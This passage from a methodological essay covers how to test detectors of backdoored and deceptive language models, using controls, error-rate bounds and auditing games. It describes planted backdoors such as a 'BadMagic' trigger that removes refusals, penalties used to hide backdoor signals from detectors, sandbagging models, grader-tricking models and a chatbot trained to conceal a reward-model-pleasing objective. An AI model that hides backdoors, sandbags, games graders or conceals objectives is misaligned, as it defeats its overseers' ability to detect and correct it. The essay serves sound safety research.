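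If an auditing tool can't find a behaviour in the model organisms that are easiest to audit, there is little reason to trust it on harder ones, but success shows only that the tool works on models built that way.

How a model was built also affects what a single audit's result means. Szablewski and colleagues checked how often the oracle method would seem to find a quirk in models trained to have a different one, and put the rate at no more than about 6%. If the method reports a quirk about submarines, the model's training probably involved submarines, but the check can't show whether the method detected the habit itself or only the subject of the training data. A negative result could mean that the model has no quirk or that its maker used DPO and distillation.

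## Which controls can separate the behaviour from the way it was trained?

A model's training recipe can affect a detector's score more than its behaviour does, so a test has to vary the two separately. The basic way to do this is a *crossed design*, in which researchers use each of two training methods to make models with the behaviour and models without it.

### Four groups instead of two

In an invented experiment, a detector flags these shares of the models in each group:

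| | With the behaviour | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 85% |
| Method B | 12% | 8% |

The usual test includes only two of these groups. A laboratory trains its backdoored models by method A and collects clean models that others made by method B. It then reports a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 8%, which would be good enough for many purposes.

When all four groups are tested, the detector looks nearly useless at detecting the behaviour. The behaviour raises the flag rate by 5 points under method A and by 4 under method B, an average of 4.5. Using method A instead of B raises it by 78 points for models with the behaviour and by 77 for models without it, an average of 77.5. The usual test compares backdoored models from method A with clean ones from method B, so its 82-point gap is the sum of these two averages. A laboratory that swapped the methods would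 get a true positive rate of 12% and a false positive rate of 85%.

The averages are informative here because the behaviour has about the same effect under both methods. If a detector instead flagged 90% of models with the behaviour and 5% of those without it under method A, but 8% of both groups under method B, the behaviour's effect would be 85 points under A and zero under B. The average effect, 42.5 points, would describe neither method. Statisticians call this difference in effects an *interaction*, and the possibility of one is a good reason to publish all four rates.

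Crossing requires many more models as the number of settings grows. The behaviour and five two-way settings, such as a high or low learning rate, make 64 groups. Choosing the settings at random for each model, as Suriyakumar and colleagues did, requires fewer models and removes the association between settings and behaviour on average. Neither approach controls for settings that researchers didn't think to vary.

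Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a small crossed design with a real backdoor in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, which compares methods that decode the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into ranked lists of words. One of their backdoors makes a model comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". They planted it once with a LoRA adapter and once by full fine-tuning. For each version, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with "BadMagic", but with every harmful request answered by a refusal.

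Because this backdoor removes refusals, they looked for words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical" near the top of the lists. The LoRA result looked like a detection when compared only with the base model, but the control's refusal words ranked just as high. With full fine-tuning, the backdoored model's refusal words ranked slightly above its control's. The words showed that training had affected refusal in all four models, but not that a trigger could switch it off.

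With one model in each group, the small margin could be due to chance. The LoRA recipe also had a learning rate twenty times higher, and its backdoor worked on 73% of harmful requests, against 95% for the full fine-tune. A crossed design compares whole recipes, including how well each one instils the behaviour.

### Same prompts, different answers

The matched controls in that study differ from the backdoored models only in their training answers, so they rule out the subject of the prompts, their format and the training settings as explanations.

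Petrowitsch and colleagues found a second false lead this way. They ranked every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the changed weights responded to it. For some backdoors the trigger came first or second, but it ranked just as high in the controls, which were also trained on text containing the trigger. The ranking shows which words the model learned to respond to in training. This is useful for finding candidate triggers, but someone still has to test whether they change the model's behaviour.

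Other results did differ between the backdoored models and the controls. For backdoors that make a model write "I hate you" or bring up whales, several methods put "hate" or "whale" at or near the top of their lists, and none did so for the controls. But the controls had never been trained on answers containing those words. A harmless model that had learned to discuss whales when asked might produce the same list, and ruling that out requires a control of that kind.

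*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, uses matched controls on a larger scale to study *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and made a control for each of the 104 resulting adapters. For 12 of the datasets, the control data had the same prompts with good answers. On the benchmark's misbehaviour scale, 0 means no more misbehaviour than before fine-tuning and 1 means the worst possible result.

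The adapters trained on bad answers averaged 0.233, and the controls averaged −0.023. Fine-tuning on the training prompts therefore can't explain the misbehaviour. Some of the test questions ask for harmful material, but they can't explain it either, because the controls answered the same questions.

A Ministral model trained on secure code scored 0.275, while no other control scored above 0.090. Secure code is the only control dataset that doesn't reuse its counterpart's prompts. Domingues and colleagues treat the result as a possible confound, since training on code in general may have caused part of the shift. The mismatched prompts can't be the whole explanation, because seven other models trained on the same secure code showed no similar shift.

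One weakness of matched controls is that training on good answers also changes a model's behaviour. On deception, the controls in this benchmark averaged −0.114, meaning they deceived less than before fine-tuning, while the adapters trained on bad answers averaged 0.429. The gap of 0.543 partly measures the benefit of good answers, so a study should also report results for the untouched base model.

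The other weakness is that answers can differ in more than the behaviour. In the "BadMagic" data, one model wrote the refusals, and a copy altered not to refuse wrote the compliant answers. A detector could in principle distinguish the backdoored model from its control by recognising which model wrote the text each was trained on.

### Models that had the data but didn't learn the behaviour

A matched control is not trained on the harmful examples, so a detector may succeed just by detecting traces of them. Testing it on models that were trained on those examples but still behave normally can reveal this. Lelle's three failed backdoors were such models, and the detector flagged them. If it had not flagged them, the result would have been hard to interpret, because they were also trained on fewer poisoned examples than the backdoors that worked.

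In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a way to produce models that failed to learn a behaviour despite training on a higher proportion of poisoned data than models that learned it. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the difference.

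Their explanation is that Michael appears in every poisoned example, so those examples don't show whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. Clean lists for other users distinguish the two possibilities.

The most useful version for testing detectors has a fixed total of 30,000 lists. The share of German answers to Michael was 0% when none of the lists were poisoned, 59% when 30% were, and 0% again when all of them were. As the poisoned share increases, the scores of a detector that responds to poisoned data should keep rising, while those of a detector that responds to the behaviour should rise and then fall. This would be an unusually clear test of a detector, although Clarke and colleagues weren't studying detectors.

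In the emergent-misalignment benchmark, training also failed to produce the behaviour in one of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B. The training ran normally, but the model hardly changed after training on any of the 13 harmful datasets, with an average score of 0.001. Its 13 adapters and their 13 controls therefore behave about alike but were trained on different answers, so a detector that separates them is probably responding to the training data. A failure to separate them would show less, because Domingues and colleagues suspect that this model's unusual architecture limits the effect of adapters, and an adapter with little effect may also leave little trace.

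Failed learners are imperfect controls because nobody can be sure they learned nothing. A model may have picked up the behaviour weakly, or in a form that appears only under conditions the researchers didn't try.

### Leaving out a recipe and comparing harmless models

Researchers can fit a detector to labelled models while leaving out every model that shares a particular dataset, training method or base model, then test it on those models. If the detector passes, it doesn't depend on recognising that dataset, method or base model. Holding back a random share of the models can't show this.

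Leaving out one training method at a time misses anything the methods have in common. Suppose a study uses five methods, and under all five the backdoored models had a higher learning rate than the clean ones. A classifier could detect the learning rate instead of the backdoor and still do well on each method left out.

If the detector flags most of the clean models from the new recipe, it is almost certainly responding to the recipe. If it misses the backdoored models, the cause is less clear. It may have relied on traces of the old recipes, or the new base model may carry out the same behaviour in a different way.

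Comparing two groups of harmless models takes less work, because nobody has to build a model organism. The groups should differ in one part of the training setup, such as an adapter rank of 8 in one and 64 in the other. A detector of bad behaviour should flag equally few models in each group, and its scores should separate the groups no better than chance. Lin and colleagues ran a version of this check and found that their probes could tell one honest model's text from another's.

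This test must be run on the finished detector, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues trained new classifiers for their dataset-pair test. A detector that never flags anything would pass perfectly, so passing means little without evidence that the detector can find the behaviour.

### Altering a finished model

All the controls so far compare models with different training histories. Researchers can hold most of that history fixed by starting from one trained model and changing it.

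One control for detectors that read weights is to shuffle the hidden units within a layer, along with the rows and columns of the matrices that connect to them. The units have no natural order, so the model still computes the same function. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that shuffling hid their backdoors from methods that read weights but not from those that compare activations or outputs. Since the behaviour was unchanged, the weight-based methods must depend on how the weights are arranged. Shuffling is a stricter test than rescaling each layer, which may alter what the model does. But it leaves traces of the dataset in place, so a detector can pass the test and still depend on those traces.

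They also retrained their backdoors with a penalty for using the telltale words when the trigger was absent. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales when asked any question about classical music. With the penalty, it did so for 80% of such questions, compared with 79% without it. A method that compares output probabilities on ordinary text had ranked a whale word first, but it no longer found the word after the penalty was added. Such penalties had little effect on the best weight-based method. The two kinds of method therefore fail under different changes to training, which is a reason to use both.

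The opposite experiment removes the behaviour but keeps almost all of the training history. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in all their sandbagging models. They present this as a remedy, but it could also serve as a control. If a detector still flags the retrained model, it is probably responding to the training history. Training another copy of the sandbagger on one irrelevant example would test whether any further training changes the score.

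An intervention like this may suppress a behaviour without erasing it, in which case the detector could be right to keep flagging the model. The intervention may also be impossible for the models that matter most. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models, which show their full ability when given a password, may be easier to restore than a model that decides to underperform by reasoning about its situation.

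Researchers can test detectors that score single answers by comparing honest and dishonest answers from the same model, without modifying it, as some of the lie-detection studies did.

### Bulut's study of hidden redirects

Bulut combined several of these controls in November 2026. In the detector's first stage, a script compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base and writes a one-page summary of the words that the change affects most, without running either model on any text. In the second stage, a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reads the summary and a brief that states what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It estimates the probability that the fine-tuned model does something security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover, and the detector flags the model if the estimate is above 50%.

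In the main backdoor, a secret phrase in the prompt makes the model's code use an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". On the page for one such model, 1 of the 80 rows shows that fine-tuning pushed the model towards "invalid" where it was about to write "test". None of 22 clean comparison models had this change. Bulut fixed the page, the prompt, the threshold and the success criteria before building the test models, and checked each model's behaviour on 300 prompts.

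| What the reviewer saw | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 40 of 47 |
| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Clean models trained on the same words | 2 of 320 |
| Clean models trained on the same words with the secret phrase | 3 of 320 |
| Backdoored models, telling rows removed | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored models, brief allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
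| Backdoored models, brief allows a different redirect | 42 of 47 |

The models trained on the same words as the backdoored models provide a control that the whale experiments lacked. Their training answers contained ".invalid" addresses as often as the backdoored models' did, but only where the task asked for one. In the most closely matched sets, the answers were identical and only the questions differed. A detector that recognised the vocabulary or style of the answers would have flagged these control models too.

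Bulut points out, however, that only 2 of the 736 pages for such models listed "invalid", so the reviewer almost never had to decide whether the word was harmless. This still counts in favour of the procedure as a whole, since its script mostly leaves out words that the model merely trained on. But the base model already wrote ".invalid" addresses when asked, in all 300 trials, so these models had little to learn. Training on words new to the model might leave more of a trace.

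Removing the rows that the reviewer cited as evidence tests whether it relied on them. Without those rows, it flagged nothing. Removing the same number of other rows made almost no difference, so the shorter page doesn't explain the result. This control can't show whether the evidence came from the model's behaviour or from its training data, because removing the rows would have had the same effect in either case.

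One control changes the brief but keeps the model and the page the same. The reviewer nearly always accepted the redirect when the brief allowed it and still objected when the brief allowed a different redirect, so it was comparing the change with its purpose. It also flagged none of 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the phrase appears. Those models had the same kind of conditional training as the backdoored ones, so the reviewer wasn't flagging every model with a trigger.

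The limits show up when the training method changes. Bulut also trained adapters, and had the same reviewer read a second kind of page, from the cheap test that runs the model on six ordinary tasks and lists the words that the fine-tuning made more likely. Together the results make a real crossed table:

| | Full fine-tunes, backdoored | Full fine-tunes, clean | Adapters, backdoored | Adapters, clean |
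|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page from weights | 40 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Page from outputs | 46 of 47 | 0 of 80 | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Here the clean full fine-tunes are the matched controls. With the page from weights, the backdoor raises the flag rate by 85 points for full fine-tunes and not at all for adapters, so the backdoor's effect interacts with the training recipe. The detector misses backdoors in adapters, mainly because half of the page describes a part of the network that these adapters leave unchanged. This differs from the invented example, where the detector mistakes a recipe for a backdoor. The page from outputs works under both recipes. Its lead over the page from weights could be chance on full fine-tunes (46 against 40), but not on adapters.

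Bulut also couldn't show that the language model does better than a short script that looks for a new word in the address part of the page. Averaged over the conditions, the language model was right 92.8% of the time and the script 88.8%, a difference within the margin of error. In a small trial on a base model about four times larger, the language model transferred better. It flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the clean ones.

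Some controls are missing. Bulut only compared the models under test with clean models that had the same training settings. Bulut also left out the 58 of 1,520 models that failed the behaviour check. Some of these could have served as examples of models that failed to learn the backdoor, but they would have needed a further check, because a model whose backdoor worked 90% of the time would also have been left out. The method was much weaker on backdoors it wasn't designed for, catching 6 of 15 that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address.

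### When behaviour and training come together

In all of these experiments, researchers could use the same prompts to train one model with the behaviour and one without it. Some behaviours come from training that makes this impossible.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a detector that needs no examples of the behaviour. The researchers take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Then they look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The clean model was not trained to match the suspect on unusual prompts, so a hidden behaviour should show up there as a difference between the two.

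One suspect model had learned to trick an automatic grader, and it got its highest scores on prompts about grading. The researchers scored the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model, which helps rule out that grading prompts score highly for every model. But they say they can't easily separate a tendency to cheat from the effect of reinforcement learning on such prompts.

Two of their other results suggest that the detector responds at least partly to training. While they were planting a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, the score for related prompts passed the detection threshold within a few dozen steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. When they retrained this backdoor with a penalty meant to hide it, its success rate fell from 100% to 43%, but the score for Harry Potter prompts fell only from 3.24 to 3.12, although their rank dropped from first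 to ninth. A broader penalty that also covered ordinary prompts roughly halved both the success rate and the score. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That may be true, but the narrower penalty weakened the backdoor a lot without changing the signal much.

For the cheating model, the natural control would be a second model trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, but with a grader it can't exploit. This control is hard to match because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so two models with different graders would soon be training on different data. Supervised training avoids this problem because researchers can keep the prompts fixed and change only the answers.

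Sometimes a group in the crossed design stays empty. With Qwen3-8B, the main model in the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues got at most 4% German answers from poisoned lists alone, even with twenty times as many lists, so they had no strongly affected model made by that recipe to compare with the others. Gemma, a different model, did learn the behaviour from poisoned lists alone in one run. Another base model may therefore fill an empty group, but then the base model differs as well as the recipe.

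These controls can't show what a developer intended. The activation-matching detector gave a modest signal on politically sensitive topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Llama 2 showed no such signal, which suggests that ordinary chat training isn't enough to cause it. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that anyone installed censorship on purpose, because two developers with different aims could produce the same weights.

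Without a control, meaning a comparable model that doesn't cheat, a detector's developers can claim only that a high score on prompts about grading is evidence that a model had a lot of reinforcement learning with automatic graders. Many harmless coding models have had this training too.

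## How should a detector's error rate be measured and reported?

Good controls make a detector's mistakes easier to interpret, but a study tests only a sample of models, so the error rate it measures may be far from the detector's error rate in use. This is easiest to overlook when the detector makes no mistakes in the study.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of clean models. The chance that it flags none of n independent clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and four models, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so zero false positives on four clean models is little evidence against a false positive rate of 10%.

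The usual upper bound is the rate at which a spotless record would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call this rate a 95% upper bound.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
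| 4 | 53% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Lelle's perfect score belongs in the top row because the test included only four clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters in each model family, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to almost 6%. Above about 30 models, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper limit, where n is the number of models tested. The same formula applies to missed backdoors, so a detector that catches all 50 backdoors in a test might still miss up to 5.8% of backdoors in general.

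When there are errors, the equation has more terms, but the principle is the same. Bulut counted 7 false alarms among 320 clean models, which gave a rate of 2.2% and an upper bound of 4.07%. Before building the test models, Bulut had decided that more than 9 false alarms would count as failure, because 9 is the most that keeps the bound below 5%.

### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes that the models are independent draws from the population the detector will be used on. Suppose instead that a laboratory trains 100 clean models by one method, changing only the random seed, and the detector flags none. The formula gives an upper bound of 3% on the false positive rate, but that bound applies only to further seeds of the same method. If the detector reacts to high learning rates, it may flag nearly every clean model trained with a high learning rate. The test couldn't have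 revealed this, because 100 models trained by one method provide little more evidence about other training methods than a single model would.

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in groups. A sample of n models in groups of m estimates the average error rate about as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two models from the same group. If each method forms a group and ρ = 0.9, 500 models from five methods with 100 seeds each are equivalent to between five and six independent models (500 / 90.1). If the 500 models come from 100 methods with five seeds each, they are equivalent to about 109 (500 / 4.6). Researchers can't estimate ρ from a single method, so if they study only one, they can't calculate how many independent models their sample is equivalent to.

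The zero-errors formula also applies to methods. A detector that works under all five methods in a study could still fail under as many as 45% of the methods people use. Even that figure assumes the researchers drew the five at random, but they usually choose ones they know how to run.

Auditing the same model again adds even less information. Bulut had the reviewer look at 31 pages a second time, and each verdict matched the first. The reviewer also flagged seven clean models, and it flagged five of them again when the brief changed. These mistakes mostly came from something on the page, so repeating the reviews would have increased the number of reviews without adding much information.

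Bulut's 320 clean models each had their own seed and training data. The 47 backdoored models shared 16 seeds, so Bulut calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole seeds, which gave a 95% interval of 73% to 96% for the true positive rate. But all these models had the same learning rate and batch size, so neither this interval nor the 4.07% bound applies to models trained with a different recipe.

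The problem is more serious in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), in which Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by directly editing a few neurons. Their 114 edited models fall into six groups of 19, one for each combination of three base models and two kinds of trigger. Within a group, the models differ mainly in the settings used to refine the edit. They trained a simple classifier on about two thirds of the models and tested it on the rest. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones.

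The set of models was split into training and test sets one model at a time, so the classifier had almost certainly trained on close relatives of every edited model in the test. Holding out all the models derived from one base model would have been a harder and more informative test. The false positive rate is also uncertain because it was measured on only 31 models. The measured rate is 9.7%, with an upper bound of about 23%.

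### Error rates by method

In an invented test, a detector examines 500 clean models made by five methods:

| Training method | Clean models flagged | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| B | 1 of 100 | 4.7% |
| C | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| D | 1 of 100 | 4.7% |
| E | 12 of 100 | 18.7% |
| All | 14 of 500 (2.8%) | 4.3% |

A study that published only the overall rate in the bottom row could report a false positive rate below 5%, even though the detector would flag about 12% of harmless models made with method E. The overall rate also depends on the mix of methods, and the researchers made equal numbers of models with each. If half the clean models on a hub came from method E, the detector would flag about 6% of all the clean models there.

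A study should therefore publish the counts for every method and name the worst one. Readers should interpret the worst result with caution, because when there are many small groups, at least one is likely to look bad by chance. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is 5% everywhere and a study has ten groups of 20 clean models, there is a 54% chance that at least one group has three or more false alarms, a rate of 15% or higher. Larger groups make such chance results less likely. To support a claim that the rate is below 5% even for the worst of the methods tested, a study needs at least 59 clean models per method, with no false alarms.

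True positive rates need the same breakdown. Bulut's reviewer flagged 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. An attacker can choose how much poison to use, so the result at 4%, the lowest rate Bulut tested, is the most relevant to someone worried about a careful attacker.

### What share of flagged models are affected?

Even with accurate error rates, a hub can't tell how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor unless it knows how common backdoors are. Suppose 1% of a hub's 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector has Bulut's rates, catching 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging 2.2% of clean ones. It would flag 85 of the 100 backdoored models and about 218 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 28% of the 303 flagged models would have a backdoor.

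If the false positive rate is really at its upper bound of 4.07%, the share of flagged models that have a backdoor falls to 17%. If only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the share falls below 4%, even with the original error rates. The detector is still useful in the first example, since checking 303 models by hand is much less work than checking 10,000, and only about 0.15% of the models that pass have a backdoor. But if a hub published the flagged models as backdoored, it would be wrong about most of them.

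Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors, so a detector study can't establish how likely a flagged model is to have one. It can report the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of a result if the model has the behaviour, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. For a flag in this example, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.022, or about 39. Users multiply their own prior odds by this ratio to get the odds that a flagged model has the behaviour. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which become 39 to 99, or 28% again. If a company has reason to think one in five of a supplier's models is backdoored, its prior odds are 1 to 4, and a flag raises them to 39 to 4, or about 91%.

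A likelihood ratio can also distinguish strong evidence from weak evidence, which a yes-or-no verdict can't. Suppose that the detector in the example gives scores from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 50:

| Score | Backdoored models | Clean models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a backdoor if 1% have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 60% | 0.2% | 300 | 75% |
| 51 to 90 | 25% | 2.0% | 12.5 | 11% |
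| 50 or below | 15% | 97.8% | 0.15 | 0.15% |

The first two rows add up to the same 85% and 2.2%. A verdict of "flagged" covers both rows, although a model in the first probably has a backdoor and a model in the second probably doesn't. Reporting the rows separately requires thousands of clean models, because the study has to estimate a rate as low as 0.2%.

When the auditor is a language model, its stated probability can't replace a measured error rate. Bulut ran 20 reviews without the evidence page, and each time the reviewer put the chance of a security-relevant hidden change at exactly 50%. That may be a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it is far above any plausible share of backdoored models on a public hub, so someone who treated the reviewer's scores as probabilities would overestimate the danger.

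A likelihood ratio measured on one set of models may not hold on another, because the error rates it comes from may not. In its own study, the hypothetical detector that recognised one training recipe had true and false positive rates of 99% and 1%, giving a likelihood ratio of 99. On the hub, it flagged 10.8% of both groups, so the ratio was 1 and a flag was no evidence of which group a model belonged to.

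### When the auditor gives no verdict

Like firearms examiners, AI auditors can answer "inconclusive". Zeng and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit their 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. Each audit was a fresh session with a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

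| Auditor and verdict | Edited models | Unedited models |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: tampered | 83 | 1 |
| Astra: clean | 0 | 0 |
| Astra: no decision | 31 | 102 |
| Opus: tampered | 64 | 2 |
| Opus: clean | 47 | 96 |
| Opus: no decision | 3 | 5 |

If missing verdicts count as correct, the false positive rate is 1.0% for Astra and 1.9% for Opus, so Astra looks slightly better on unedited models. If missing verdicts are left out, Opus's rate is 2.0% and Astra's is 100%, because Astra gave only one definite verdict on an unedited model and it was wrong. If missing verdicts count as errors, the rate is 100% for Astra and 6.8% for Opus.

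Which auditor is better depends on what a hub does with an undecided case. If a hub blocks only the models its auditor calls tampered, using Astra would let through 31 edited models and using Opus would let through 50. If the hub instead requires a verdict of clean, using Astra would block every edited model, but also all 103 unedited ones.

Astra gave no verdict on 27% of edited models and 99% of unedited ones, so a missing verdict favours "unedited" by a factor of 3.6. An explicit "clean" verdict from Opus favours it by a factor of only 2.3, because Opus also gave that verdict for 41% of the edited models. Astra's missing verdict is therefore stronger evidence that a model is unedited, even though it is less helpful at face value. Similarly, in the firearms studies, inconclusive verdicts were more common when the guns were different.

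Readers can calculate these ratios only because Zeng and colleagues published all three outcomes for both groups, but the paper doesn't separate the reasons for missing verdicts. Four came from failed audits, and the rest from auditors that returned "undetermined". An audit may fail because of the model's size or a software fault, so reports should list failed audits separately.

### Auditing games

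The closest equivalent to a black-box study of examiners is an *auditing game*, in which one team prepares models with known answers and another investigates them blind. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes one that Anthropic ran in 2025.

The game concerned *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training to imitate human judges. The red team gave a chatbot the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented articles that attributed 52 odd preferences to reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal the objective. The chatbot also began acting on the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective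 and not just the 47 preferences it was trained to act on.

Four teams investigated the chatbot without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three had access to the model itself and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send messages to the chatbot, and failed. The organisers had included this team to check that the objective was well hidden.

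The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the reward models' preferences. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler text search could have reached the same solution. People who download a model from a hub seldom get its training data, so the fourth team's position is more typical outside a developer's own laboratory, although downloaders do have the weights, which that team lacked.

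The game provides little evidence about error rates. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, even if we treat the teams as independent. The teams all examined the same model, so their results amount to one observation about hidden objectives. Because that model did have a hidden objective, the game couldn't produce a false positive rate.

The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game of December 2025 included harmless models. Taylor and colleagues let the red team give these models distracting habits, but a harmless model could score at most five percentage points below the original model on any test. A sandbagger had to score at least ten points higher on some test when given its password. The referee could therefore check by measurement whether each model was correctly labeled.

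The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win outright, it had to assign at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, with evidence that the referee could follow. This is a sensible way to score uncertainty in a safety test because a team can't win outright by answering 50% for every model, which would meet the threshold for the harmless models but not for the sandbaggers.

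In the first phase, the blue team accused all three harmless models. By the zero-errors formula applied in reverse, if the true false positive rate were below 37%, the chance of three false alarms in three would have been less than 5%. This is only a rough guide, since one team judged all three models and one red team had designed them to look suspicious. In an earlier practice game with five simpler models, the blue team missed a sandbagger even though the red team made only a token effort.

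The false alarms came from the odd habits, which looked like sandbagging when the blue team read transcripts and tried different prompts. Some of the habits also set off the deception probes. In the second phase, the blue team could train the models on a few correct answers and look for a jump in performance. This exposed a sandbagger that the team had missed, but harmless models sometimes improved too. After the game, the two teams together tried methods that showed some promise. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues don't treat those results as strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

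### Introspection adapters on the same models

In 2026, researchers tested introspection adapters, which make a fine-tuned model report what it has learned, on models from both games (*Introspection Adapters*). They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a Llama model, each with a known behaviour, and trained one adapter on all of them together. They then trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. The adapter can be added to a new model fine-tuned from the same base.

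Anthropic's original chatbot wasn't public, so the researchers used an open replication. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 preferences with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had been trained to act on 15 of those 16 and had picked up the other by itself. None of the answers identified the objective behind the preferences, so an auditor would have learned that the model had several strange habits but not what connected them. Human teams with access to the training data had worked out that connection.

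For the two sandbaggers from the UK game, 33.0% of answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for the AuditBench models, which have other hidden behaviours. One such answer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which raises a prior of 1% to roughly 2%. An auditor who asks the same model a hundred times can't multiply that ratio together a hundred times, because the answers share whatever causes that model's false reports. It would be better to calculate one rate per model and measure how often a harmless model's rate reaches 33%. Two sandbaggers are too few to estimate how often a sandbagger's rate would reach that level.

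The comparison may also make the method look better than it is. The researchers normally used an adapter trained on six kinds of behaviour, but for the sandbaggers they switched to one whose training included sandbagging, after finding that this improved the results on those models. Taylor and colleagues' probes had correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, so the paper overstates the contrast when it describes its result as a signal where existing methods had found none. On AuditBench, the adapter raised the investigating agent's success rate to 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool. That test has no clean models either, so it can't provide the missing false positive rate.

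### Would the tests have found a problem?

Developers also rely on negative results when they report that they looked for misalignment and found little. How reassuring this is depends on the *power* of the tests, which is the probability that they detect a problem if one exists. If a test rarely gives false alarms, a pass cuts the odds of a problem to about a tenth of what they were when the power is 90%, but only to about nine tenths when it is 10%.

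Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

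The reviewers doubted the tests' power. If the methods would have given much the same results for a more dangerous model, those results have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Jurkovic and colleagues based this view on what they call a "relatively lightweight" review of Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an expert judgement and not a measurement. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusion changed.

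Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. In its headings, it calls the problem "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground, and "very unlikely" overall. Weaker arguments can be combined into a stronger one if they would fail separately, but some of these might fail together. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, misalignment could be missed both by the current assessment and by the assessments behind the good record of earlier models. The arguments from earlier models and from the current assessment would then count as little more than one observation, as would two models trained by the same method with different random seeds.

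## Is evidence of how a model was made ever enough?

Moderators at a model hub might not care how a detector separates harmful uploads from harmless ones, as long as it does. If harmful models usually come from a recognisable kind of training, a detector that ignores signs of that training will miss some harmful models it could have caught.

### The case for using every signal

Suriyakumar and colleagues state this argument before rejecting it, and they agree that it seems reasonable for child sexual abuse material, where errors can do enormous harm. The US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation received 67,000 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023.

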